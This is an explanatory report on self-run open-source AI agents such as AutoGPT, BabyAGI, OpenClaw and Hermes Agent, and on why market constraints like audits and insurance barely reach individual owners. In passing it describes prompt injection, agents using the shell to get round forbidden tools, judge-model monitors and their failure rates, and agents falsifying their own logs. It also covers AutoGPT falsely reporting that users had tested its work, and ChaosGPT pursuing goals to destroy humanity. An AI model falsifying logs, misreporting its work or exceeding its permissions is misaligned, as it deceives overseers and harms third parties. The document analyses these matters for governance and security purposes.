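# Open-source AI agents run by individuals, and how far market constraints reach them

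## What are self-run AI agents, and which market constraints do they escape?

A self-run AI agent is a program that an individual sets up for their own purposes, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as reading mail, running commands, booking a table or writing to other people. The software is usually free and open-source, so anyone can download, read and change the code. Such programs have circulated since 2023. They reached a wide public in early 2026 with OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had released as a weekend project in November 2025.

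Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, installed OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) recounted that he first had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's chat service. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Boyd decided that the software was dangerous and rewrote parts of it himself, according to the fuller version of the story in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

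No company had sold Boyd this program, and only Boyd had judged it safe to connect to his contacts. People in AI governance often argue that markets push AI towards caution, because buyers, auditors and insurers prefer systems with known limits. Those who argue this are mostly thinking of companies and public bodies. Whether the argument also applies to Boyd depends on what each of those pressures requires to work.

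### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and the companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes agents from mere tools by how far they act directly in the world, over a long period, with little human instruction on how to do so. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, also requires an agent to keep some memory between sessions and to be able to act without a person approving each step.

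The software around the model is called the agent framework, or harness. *SIA* (2026) defines the harness as every part of an agent that is fixed code and not model output. The framework sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns text. If that text calls a tool, for example to open a file or send an email, the framework carries out the call, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is done or something else stops it.

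OpenClaw is a framework with no model of its own. When the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard set it up for Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, he picked a name and a personality for the agent, connected it to WhatsApp and Telegram, and chose Anthropic's Claude as its model. Claude is an API model, which means it runs on the provider's servers and the framework reaches it over the internet. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the framework is free but the model's host may charge per token. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The agent's owner is the person who sets it up, pays for it and gives it access.

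### Why institutional buyers favour bounded AI

A company can seldom just install an agent. Security staff examine what the product can access, and lawyers negotiate a contract that settles where data goes and who bears a loss. Auditors will later want records, the insurer will want to know what controls exist, and a manager has to sign off on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this to how organisations have long managed imperfect people, by giving each role the fewest permissions it needs, preventing one person from both starting and approving a consequential action, keeping an audit trail and checking suppliers. Corporate governance practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want similar controls for agents. One insists on human validation before an agent changes machinery settings, and several fear an agent that keeps setting itself tasks with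 no clear owner to shut it off.

Each of these steps costs money, but less when the product is bounded, meaning that it does a defined job with listed permissions, keeps records and can be stopped. A reviewer can work through what a system with three permissions might do, but an agent that extends itself is much harder to review. When Béchard sent his agent some voice memos to transcribe, it downloaded transcription software from a public code library and installed it, which would have made any earlier security review out of date. So of two products with similar abilities, the bounded one should win more contracts, which gives vendors a reason to build it.

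*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the best published case for market constraints on AI. It treats AI risk as a market failure because the price of an AI system leaves out the harm it may do to others, so developers and users take more risk than they would if they had to pay for that harm. Tomei and colleagues describe four mechanisms that could put the risk back into the price. Insurers can charge more for riskier systems, auditors can certify safer ones, large purchasers can write standards into their contracts, and investors can check a company's exposure before investing. All four depend on information, so they call for standardised disclosures about how a system was built and where it is used. Their case studies, which are commercial real estate, the video-call company Zoom, NASA's Apollo programme and the BP oil spill, all centre on large organisations.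 They also want the demands on an entity to fit its size, a sensible rule that would presumably leave a private household with very little to disclose.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for high-risk systems, takes the argument furthest. Insurers would deny cover to any system without a certificate, making it commercially unusable. A hospital cannot run uninsured software on its patients, but the scheme would not constrain a man who uses an agent to get his news at 5:30 in the morning, because his use is not commercial.

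Some evidence suggests that the pressure on organisations is real. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names doubts about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, though the experts include staff of companies that sell agents. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that combined enterprise-grade security with a design intended primarily to run on the user's own machine. We would expect this gap if developers invest in security mainly when they sell to institutions. But a comparison of eight platforms can't establish the cause, and software with access to a person's files and passwords is hard to secure whoever the customer is.

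OpenClaw lets individuals run agents at home without a firm between them and the model's developer. In 2024 it was still reasonable to think that most agents would pass through such a buyer. Weil and colleagues expected a small number of developers to supply the models and many firms to procure "AI agent labor" from them.

### What each constraint needs in order to work

Procurement constrains a seller when someone other than the enthusiast who wants the product can turn it down, and when that refusal harms the seller. Boyd wanted the agent, approved it, installed it and supervised it. The security guidance for OpenClaw assumes this arrangement, a personal assistant with one trusted operator. Boyd's refusal would not have lost Steinberger a sale either. Steinberger told Bloomberg, in the text that The Star carried, that an open-source project cannot be released too early, since anyone can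 take part from the start, and that he meant the software for technically skilled people who understood the risk. He also said that he had brought in a security expert, so public criticism may have a little of the effect that a buyer's demands would, though it cannot hold up an installation. Investors' due diligence is an even weaker constraint, because a free weekend project has no investors to satisfy.

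An audit needs a record that the agent cannot alter, and a reader with the right and a reason to look at it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says the record should show who acted on the system's output, who could have overruled it, and how things turned out. It also notes that in July 2026 agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs, which is a strong reason to keep the log out of the agent's reach. This is difficult in a home set-up. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that an agent acts with its user's privileges, so it can probably edit any file the owner can, including the log, unless the owner takes special care. Only the owner could have overruled the agent, and the owner may have been asleep when it acted. Even a perfect log would lack a reader, because no outsider has standing to ask for it until something has gone badly wrong.

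Insurance is the weakest of the constraints, even for companies. An insurer needs information about what it is covering, some history of losses, and settled rules on who is liable. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association found that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria the industry uses to judge whether a risk is insurable, and strains five more. CSIS mainly blames missing information, because insurers cannot see which models a client runs, how the client governs them, or whether the controls the client describes exist. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* adds that insurers cannot price the risk until governments clarify liability.

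Others are more hopeful. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, and sees an opening for specialist insurers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout co-wrote, describes how a client could attract customers by improving its security. Trout has a commercial interest in this view, as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of service. The argument also depends on the client having customers to attract.

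Insurance can cover private activities. Weil and colleagues give the example of car insurance, which the law requires drivers to carry and which insurers discount for people who drive safely. Insurers can count a driver's accidents and identify a car by its number plate. But someone who runs an agent at home has no general duty to insure it, and to earn a small premium, an insurer would have to find out what software is on that person's computer and keep track of its changing permissions.

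Finally, liability needs a defendant whom the victim can find and who can pay. *AI Deployment Authorisation* cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that liability deters harm only when somebody can price the risk and assign it to a party. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that an agent's identity is transient and that neither dismissal nor a lawsuit deters it, so any deterrence has to work on the human behind it. But *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as cheap to create and hard to trace to a responsible party, and grants that individuals have honest reasons not to show their legal identity to every website their agent visits.

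Another constraint is the threat of having to pay damages. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they own too little to pay a court award. Weil and colleagues apply the term to people who misuse AI, such as terrorists, but it fits any owner whose agent does more damage than the owner's savings could cover. For small harms, this constraint survives better than the others, because an owner with a house and a traceable account is worth suing for a few thousand dollars. It weakens as the damage grows, and fails when nobody can tell whose agent caused it.

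An agent run at home does have one item on the corporate list, a named person who answers for it, since only one person could. But the household has no second person with the power to say no.

### Partial cases

Some owners are hard to classify as either an institution or a private individual, such as a plumber who lets an agent answer enquiries and send out quotes. Some market pressure reaches this agent, because customers can go elsewhere after a bad quote, the tax office expects proper accounts, and the plumber may already carry liability insurance for the trade. But the plumber still chooses, reviews and supervises the agent alone, and nobody reads its logs.

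An employee who brings a home agent to work is nearly the opposite case. The organisation has every constraint in place, but the agent bypasses them. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that company data flows to providers that have no contract with the company, a model executes commands on a machine that holds credentials and source code, and afterwards no one can tell which agent did what. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. The survey was commissioned by a vendor of control tools, which had an interest in a high number, and the paper calls the figures rough. Even a much lower figure would mean that procurement often fails to stop agents inside the institutions where the market argument should be strongest. Michael Freeman of the security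 company Armis told Bloomberg that attackers had breached some of its customers through OpenClaw, but he gave no details.

The employee's case differs from Boyd's because the employer may have to pay for the harm. As Weil and colleagues explain, American law holds employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, so a victim may find a solvent defendant even though no one at the company agreed to the agent. This gives the employer a motive to search for such agents, which no one has in a private home.

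Market pressure can also reach a hobbyist who pays for an API model, through the model provider. The provider receives every request the framework sends, can suspend the account, and has investors, lawyers and large corporate customers of its own. Running an open-weight model on the owner's own machine removes this link. The Singapore Consensus describes the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards in such models as relatively easy to remove.

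### External harm

Much of what can go wrong with a self-run agent falls on its owner, who may lose files, money or a password. External harm is harm to someone else that the owner does not pay for. If an agent deletes a friend's photographs and the owner pays to recover them, the harm is not external, because the cost falls on the person who could have prevented it and who now has a reason to take care next time. The strangers who received messages from Boyd's agent suffered very mild external harm. Economists would call it an externality, a cost missing from the price, which is the problem Tomei and colleagues start from.

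Owners do set limits voluntarily, but these tend to address risks to the owners themselves. Béchard's friend planned to give his agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit, as an experiment. Hobbyists bought separate Mac mini computers for their agents, partly to isolate them, and *Agents Unleashed* reports that the machines sold out. Such precautions cap what the owner can lose, but they don't stop an agent from sending unwanted messages to strangers on the owner's contact list.

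## What did AutoGPT and BabyAGI do, and why did interest fade?

The first individually run AI agents to attract a mass following appeared in the spring of 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" to write business plans and marketing copy. He wanted GPT-4 to run a company by itself (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). He described a prototype on Twitter on 28 March. A friend called it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, and the name stuck.

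Two days later Toran Bruce Richards, who runs the software company Significant Gravitas from Edinburgh, uploaded a program called Auto-GPT (later AutoGPT) to the code-sharing site GitHub. Nakajima published BabyAGI's code on 2 April, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. Both programs sent prompts over the internet to OpenAI's models rather than using models the two men had trained, so anyone with an OpenAI account could run them with some effort.

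Auto-GPT collected 44,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). Within weeks it had more stars than Python, the language it was written in, as Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* noted. BabyAGI was much smaller, at 140 lines including blanks and comments, compared with about 7,300 for Auto-GPT. Its author, Nakajima, wrote in the README that he was new to open source and would look at other people's changes at night, once his children were in bed.

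### BabyAGI's loop

The owner gives BabyAGI an objective and a first task, usually "Make a todo list". The program then repeats four steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model, together with the objective, and the model writes a result.
2. It stores that result in a vector database, a store that can find texts by similarity of meaning.
3. It sends the model the objective, the latest result and the unfinished tasks, and asks for new tasks.
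4. It asks the model to put the whole list in order, and starts again.

In Nakajima's first version of BabyAGI, the model only wrote about doing tasks. If a task was to email a customer, it produced a paragraph about emailing a customer. Other developers soon added tools, including a group that worked on LangChain, an open-source library for linking prompts together. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes the version without tools as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks".

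The code in that guide never checks whether the agent has met the objective, so the loop runs until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, or forever if the owner sets no limit. The instruction for ordering the task list includes the words "Do not remove any tasks." Before each task, the program looks up five earlier tasks in its memory but passes only their names to the model, without the results. When the model creates new tasks, it gets a list of the remaining tasks but not of the finished ones.

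### A weather report in ten rounds

The test objective in LangChain's guide was a weather report for San Francisco. The model had no tools, so it made the weather up. It forecast 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit in the second round and 60 to 70 in the third. The run then ended because the guide limited it to three rounds.

LangChain's *BabyAGI* prints a second run, in which the agent had a web search tool and was told to write a short weather report. The model only had to make a to-do list in the first round, but it returned more or less the report itself: sunny and 70 degrees, with light winds and low humidity. A person would have stopped there, but the program prompted the model for new tasks and got eight, which included making two graphs and researching the previous week's weather but not writing the report.

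By the end of the second round, twelve tasks were waiting, the last cut off mid-sentence, probably because the model's reply had hit a length limit. In the fourth round, the model had to find the past week's average rainfall but returned a garbled forecast. In the eighth, it had to draw a graph but had no tool for doing so, and it returned only a description, "A graph showing the temperature, wind speed, and humidity" for the past week. In the ninth, its output described another graph as already "created". The model gave the past month's average wind speed as 3.2 metres per second in the fifth task, and as 2.7 when the same task came back in the tenth round.

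We can't establish a failure rate from one demonstration, and LangChain was using a model older than the best version of GPT-4. But a Tom's Hardware reviewer saw the same behaviour in April 2023. When asked for five Windows tutorials, BabyAGI wrote the first, then replaced its list and started again at number one, until the reviewer stopped it from the keyboard.

### What AutoGPT added

At each step, AutoGPT's model returned its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command from a fixed menu. The commands included searching the web, reading and writing files, running code and starting other agents.

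By default, AutoGPT waited for the owner to type "y" before every command. The owner could also approve the next hundred steps at once, or remove the pause by switching on continuous mode. AutoGPT's developers advise against continuous mode in their user guide, because the agent may run forever or take actions its owner would not normally authorise. They also provide a cap on the number of steps and, by default, confine the agent's file access to one folder. The owner can lift all of these limits by changing the settings.

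AutoGPT's approval step depended on the user's care. While writing a tutorial for Tom's Hardware, the agent proposed testing the draft on a group of users. The reviewer didn't know how it would find any and wondered whether it was about to start emailing people, but he typed yes to see what would happen. Ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback, although no users had tested it. If the agent had been able to send email, the only safeguard would have been the approval that the reviewer gave out of curiosity.

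### Why the agents failed

The reviewer's best result was a three-page website for an imaginary design firm, which took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. According to the instructions, the firm collected no user data, but the privacy policy listed names, addresses and browsing habits that it might collect. AutoGPT also planned to upload the pages to a server it couldn't access, then proceeded as if the upload had succeeded.

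A chatbot makes mistakes like these too, but its user can correct them before the next prompt. In an agent, each output becomes part of the next input. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, then a 20-step task succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Xiao thought a small AutoGPT task typically took 50 steps, which would reduce the success rate to about 8 per cent.

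The 95 per cent figure is assumed for illustration, and real steps are not independent. An agent that notices and repairs a mistake succeeds more often than the formula implies, but one that builds on an upload that never happened may never recover. The 2023 agents were poor at noticing mistakes. Sequoia Capital's reviewer watched an agent planning a child's birthday try to open a nonexistent file of the daughter's preferences. Agents also got stuck when a website returned an error, because the model did not infer that it might need to log in.

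Lost context made this worse. The version of GPT-4 that Xiao priced could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, including its reply, so a long run soon exceeded the limit. The vector database was meant to compensate by storing old results, but these helped only if the program retrieved the right ones. Xiao reported that some users' agents were still stuck in loops after running all night, and attributed this to the small set of commands available and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts.

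The owner paid for every step, even when the agent was going in circles. Xiao assumed that each step used the full 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 tokens of input at 3 cents per thousand and 1,600 tokens of output at 6 cents per thousand. At those rates, a step cost 28.8 cents and 50 steps cost $14.40. This estimate is high, since many calls were shorter and the reviewer for Tom's Hardware put a request at a fraction of a cent. But AutoGPT had no way to save a successful run for reuse, so an owner who had paid for a Christmas recipe would pay the full price again for a Thanksgiving one.

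This describes the models of 2023, and current models complete far longer tasks. The formula helps to explain why the change could feel sudden. If the success rate per step rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from about 8 per cent to about 60 per cent.

### ChaosGPT

About a week after AutoGPT's release, someone gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and switched on continuous mode. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported on the video that the user posted. The agent, ChaosGPT, searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It started a second agent to help with the research, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to persuade it to help, failed, and went back to searching alone.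 Its only effect on the outside world was to post two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

Vice's reporter found this funny, but a user on AutoGPT's chat server did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* presented it as a sign of what malicious individuals might do with agents that need little human oversight. Both reactions seem fair to us. The episode is no evidence that AutoGPT was dangerous in April 2023, but it took only about a week for somebody to give a freely available agent the worst goal they could think of and let it run unsupervised. The only refusal came from the model behind the helper agent, and neither the framework nor the owner added any other barrier.

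### A market constraint, or a technical limit?

There are no good counts of how many people kept running these programs. GitHub stars can't show a decline because people seldom remove them, so the signs are indirect. The reviewer for Tom's Hardware could not find one practical use that either program handled well. A commenter on the forum post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* tried both for a few days and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful work out of them. By 2024 someone had opened an issue titled "Project still active?" on BabyAGI's GitHub page, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / yoheinakajima/babyagi issues and pull requests*.

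People most likely stopped using the agents because they did not work. No auditor had found fault with them and no insurer had refused cover. In a loose sense this was still market pressure, because owners paid for every call, got little for their money and went elsewhere. That pressure even produced some restraint. Nakajima's follow-up, BabyCatAGI, draws up its task list once and then works through it, as E2B describes, which removes the step that had kept the weather report from ending. He had no corporate buyer to please, but a bounded agent was more likely to finish.

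That kind of pressure favors limits on an agent only as long as they help its owner. For example, Sequoia Capital's reviewer suggested in 2023 removing some of AutoGPT's more powerful commands "until the models get better", and in the same list asked for more plugins, a better browser and better models. Every item would make the agent more useful to the person running it. Some, such as checks on a command before it runs, would also protect other people, but only as a by-product. An agent that did its owner's work well and occasionally bothered strangers would have kept its users.

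So most of what held these agents back was a technical limit, which has since eased. The newsletter *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* says of the new generation that "this time the agents actually work", and calls that the problem. The dependence on OpenAI was already loosening in 2023, when BabyAGI could run on a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama, though in the README Nakajima forbade anyone to post links to the model files.

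### What became of the two projects

Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI to an archive in September 2024 and reused the name for a more ambitious framework in which an agent writes and stores its own functions. In the README, which Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* reproduces, he warned that he had never held a job as a developer and that the code was "Not meant for production use". AutoGPT became a business, and Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023, after the first excitement had passed. In *What is AutoGPT?*, Belcic describes AutoGPT as a platform for automating workflows, with uses that include market research and supply chains.

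The ideas behind AutoGPT and BabyAGI spread further than the programs themselves. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* credits Nakajima's script with teaching thousands of developers the basic pattern and influencing two later frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. In CrewAI, which João Moura released in December 2023, the programmer defines each agent and assigns its tasks. In LangGraph, from the makers of LangChain, the programmer lays out the possible steps as a graph. In Microsoft's AutoGen, several agents work on a problem by exchanging messages. All three were tools for programmers to build with. Individuals who wanted a finished assistant that could run on a home computer and answer text messages had to wait for OpenClaw.

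## How do OpenClaw and Hermes Agent work?

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project, a relay for WhatsApp messages that Peter Steinberger built with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He called the resulting assistant Clawdbot. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, 2026). InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported a September overhaul of its installation, memory, skills and security, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) covers a later release, so accounts from the spring are partly out of date.

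Nous Research, an AI lab in New York, released Hermes Agent in February 2026. The lab's page, *Hermes Agent*, lists the version as 0.20.5. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for free. A non-profit foundation now oversees OpenClaw. It is funded by donations and sells nothing. Nous Research has venture investors and sells subscriptions that include access to models, but an owner can run Hermes without a subscription.

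The most detailed comparison of the two comes from OpenClaw's developers, who read both projects' code on 27 August 2026. They compete with Nous Research, which develops Hermes, and did not test either program under attack. But they link their claims to specific files and credit Hermes with several controls that OpenClaw lacks or leaves turned off.

### The gateway and the tools

An OpenClaw owner installs a program called the gateway, which runs continuously on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. It connects to the owner's chat apps, keeps track of conversations and passes messages to the model. Weidener and colleagues counted at least 15 supported chat services, including WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage. The data stays on the owner's machine, with no central server between owner and agent. OpenClaw's developers say that, by default, an installation contacts the foundation only to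 check for a new version. The foundation therefore has no obvious way to see what an agent is doing or to stop it.

For each message, the framework builds a prompt from the agent's instructions, memory, available tools and conversation history. If the prompt is too long for the model, the framework first has the model summarise the older messages. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* describes this as common to both programs. Summarising eases the loss of context that hampered AutoGPT.

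The tools let the model read and edit files, control a browser, schedule jobs, start other agents and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The shell matters most because it lets the agent use almost any program on the computer. It can also let the agent get around restrictions on other tools. In an example from OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, an owner forbids the tool for writing files but allows the shell, and the agent can still write files with a shell command.

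In OpenClaw, an incoming email can start a separate session, which the owner can restrict to a few tools, and the agent sends mail through skills. Hermes treats email as another chat. It checks the sender, then lets the model answer with whatever tools the owner has configured. In both systems, text from outsiders reaches a model that can take actions. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the model will follow them as if the owner had written them.

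### Memory and SOUL.md

OpenClaw keeps its memory in Markdown files, which are plain text with simple formatting, and adds an index for searching them. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from a research group that runs several of these agents, describes the agent as a model that gets its identity, memory and abilities from a set of text files. The owner can edit these files, and so can anything else with access to the folder, usually including the agent.

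Hermes adds two memory files to its prompts, one about the user's preferences and one about working methods and lessons learned. The model calls a memory tool to add entries, and it merges related entries when a file is full. It makes these changes without asking, unless the owner turns on an approval step. A false entry, whether added by mistake or planted by an attacker, could therefore influence later conversations until somebody notices it.

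The file SOUL.md sets out the agent's character. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the model to have opinions and to look for an answer before asking the owner. The line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for" could also protect other people.

That line works only if the model follows it. The framework puts SOUL.md into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and the model interprets it like any other text. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) calls this a soft constraint, which a well-made prompt injection can get round, and argues for fixed checks in the code that runs the tools. OpenClaw's developers seem to agree. In their *SOUL.md personality guide*, they recommend using the file for tone, humour and bluntness, and tell owners not to fill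 it with security policy. Hermes also has a SOUL.md file, according to a comparison by the software company Firecrawl.

### Scheduled work, skills and models

A chatbot acts only when someone writes to it. OpenClaw can also act without a message, because timed signals called heartbeats wake the agent to look for work. Originally, the agent woke every 30 minutes and read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md. The developers have since moved heartbeats into OpenClaw's general scheduler, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains. Setup now creates one job, "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes until the owner changes or deletes it. Hermes owners can use ordinary language to schedule tasks, such as a morning briefing or a backup, which the agent carries out unattended.

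The agent can also schedule work for itself. A job it creates with OpenClaw's scheduling tool keeps running after the original chat ends, so an owner who asked for a reminder in March may still have an agent acting on it in June.

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches the agent a task. OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, held at least 5,705 skills when Weidener and colleagues collected their data in early 2026. A skill's developer declares which permissions it needs, but Ge found in March that nothing checked this declaration against what the skill did when it ran. Malicious skills can exploit that gap. ClawHub now displays the results of security scans, but if a scan is unfinished or out of date, the agent's owner may get only a warning and can still install the skill.

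The owner also picks the model. OpenClaw works with API models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, and with open-weight models that run on the owner's computer through a program called Ollama. An owner can use a strong model for conversation and a cheap one for heartbeats. OpenClaw can also hand the loop to a model provider's harness, such as OpenAI's Codex, while the gateway keeps control of the chats and the stored data.

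### How Hermes writes its own skills

Hermes can use skills that other people have written, and it also writes its own. When the model judges that it has solved a problem that took a long time, or fixed an error, it calls a tool that saves the method as a skill. It can start from those instructions next time, which AutoGPT could not do.

A background program called the Curator keeps Hermes's collection of skills from growing without limit. It archives any skill unused for more than 90 days and has a model decide whether to keep, merge or archive the others. Hermes also accepts a lasting goal. After each response, a second model judges whether the agent has reached the goal, a test BabyAGI lacked. If it hasn't, the agent continues, up to a maximum number of turns.

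Because a model judges whether a method worked, Hermes may save a failed method and repeat the mistake. Skills that the agent writes for itself can also make an earlier security review outdated, as can software it installs itself.

### One heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw's earlier documentation describes a heartbeat in the most detail, and the current version works in much the same way. For example, an owner might copy the line "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?" from the developers' sample checklist and go to bed.

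A timer triggers the agent's regular runs, called heartbeats. By default they continue all night, but the owner can limit them to certain hours. The gateway delays a heartbeat if the agent is busy and skips it if the checklist is empty, which saves the cost of a call to the model.

The gateway then assembles the text for the model. It starts with the system prompt, which includes SOUL.md, and the tools. It then adds the history of the agent's main conversation, which can bring a single heartbeat to about 100,000 tokens. Owners can cut this to between 2,000 and 5,000 by starting each heartbeat in a fresh session. At the end, where the owner's message would normally be, the gateway inserts a fixed instruction to read the checklist, follow it strictly and leave old tasks alone. The instruction ends with "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK."

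The model's first reply is a request to read the checklist. The framework reads the file and calls the model again, which returns a shell command that fetches unread email. Before running the command, the gateway uses ordinary code to check whether the owner has forbidden the tool, then where the command should run, and then whether the owner's policy requires approval. The default policy doesn't require approval, so the command runs.

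Suppose one of the emails is from an airline that has moved the owner's flight. The model may just write an alert and finish, or it may also return a command that accepts the new flight. That command passes through the same checks and, under the default settings, also runs without anyone's approval.

If the owner had turned approvals on, the gateway would have held each command that needed approval and sent a request to the owner's app. If a request goes unanswered, it expires and the command does not run. If the gateway cannot reach any app, it refuses the command by default. An approval covers one exact command in one folder. If the command involves a script, the gateway also checks that the file has not changed since the approval.

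These approvals apply to shell commands. Messages the agent sends through its chat connection would probably not trigger them, so turning approvals on might not have stopped Chris Boyd's agent from sending hundreds of texts.

OpenClaw starts on a timer and by default runs commands without asking its owner. In 2023, AutoGPT started only when its owner gave it a goal, and by default it waited for the owner to type "y" before each command. In earlier versions of OpenClaw, the framework sent the owner nothing if the model replied HEARTBEAT_OK and treated any other text as an alert. The current version uses NO_REPLY as the silent reply, keeps the checklist in private notes attached to the job, and sends alerts to the owner's direct chat.

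### Which settings decide autonomy

OpenClaw's developers write that "Sandboxing and exec approvals are off by default." A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, and "exec" is short for executing a shell command. A new OpenClaw agent therefore works directly on the owner's computer and runs commands without asking for approval. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* called this combination "YOLO mode" and described it as the default.

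According to the later version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an owner who wants more control can have OpenClaw block all commands, run only those on a list, ask about any that are not on the list, or have a second model review them first. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes a simpler menu for each session, with the choices Read only, Ask me, Auto-review and Full access. If the owner chooses nothing, the session takes its policy from the general settings, according to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*. Where that policy amounts to full access, the agent can also request lasting changes to OpenClaw's own configuration, and permitted changes go through without a prompt.

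Having a second model review commands seems like a good compromise because it works while the owner is asleep. Ge tested this approach, though not OpenClaw's own reviewer, on 1,081 sample tool calls. Five language models acting as judges stopped 93 to 98.5 per cent of the malicious calls that came from prompt injection or planted documents, but were less reliable with malicious skills. The full set of defences added about a second to a typical call.

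False alarms are the larger problem. Ge calculates that if one call in a hundred is an attack, only 22.7 per cent of the calls the best local judge blocks are real attacks, which means more than three false alarms for each attack blocked. An owner whose agent keeps stopping for no good reason has an incentive to switch the judge off. The attackers in Ge's test also knew nothing about the judge, but real attackers could adapt to it.

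Hermes has stricter defaults for some unattended work. Its code bans certain commands and flags others for review. In scheduled jobs, where nobody is present to review them, it refuses flagged commands by default, though some other unattended modes can approve them automatically. These safeguards work only if the rules recognise a command as dangerous. According to the Hermes security policy, "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system".

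The developers choose the defaults, and the owner can change them. Owners have a practical reason to leave approvals off, because an agent that waits for approval at 3 a.m. gets nothing done until morning. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) nevertheless calls agents of this type "insecure by default". It argues that reading untrusted text, acting without supervision, loading extensions and holding broad access are each manageable on their own but dangerous when combined in a single loop. The argument is based on the agents' design, and the paper reports no experiment. It adds that an agent can do harm without an attacker, for example by misreading a vague request and deleting the wrong files.

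### What a security review would find

The following table sets both programs against the main demands of a company's security staff, mainly from the August comparison by OpenClaw's developers.

| A reviewer would ask for | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate identities for users | Individual roles available, off by default; strangers get a pairing code if the owner keeps that setting | Separate profiles available; all authorised users of one chat connection have equal trust |
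| Approval before commands run | Available, off by default | On for flagged commands, with automatic approval on some unattended routes |
| Isolation from the rest of the computer | Available, off by default | Available if the owner configures it |
| Limits on what the agent may do | The code blocks any tool that the owner forbids | Fixed bans on some commands, plus any that the owner adds |
| Logs | On for runs and tool use, off for messages | Session records, with optional export to monitoring software |

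In March 2026, Ge reviewed OpenClaw's code against a similar list and did not give it full marks on any item. Ge rated isolation as partial because it was optional, and found no fixed checks on tool calls and no credentials limited to the current task. Ge also rated logging as partial because an agent controlled by an attacker could overwrite the logs. The list came from Ge's own proposed architecture, which is a demanding standard for a hobby project. By August, the developers had documented tool checks in code and narrower credentials for work on remote machines, so Ge's ratings on those two items no longer hold.

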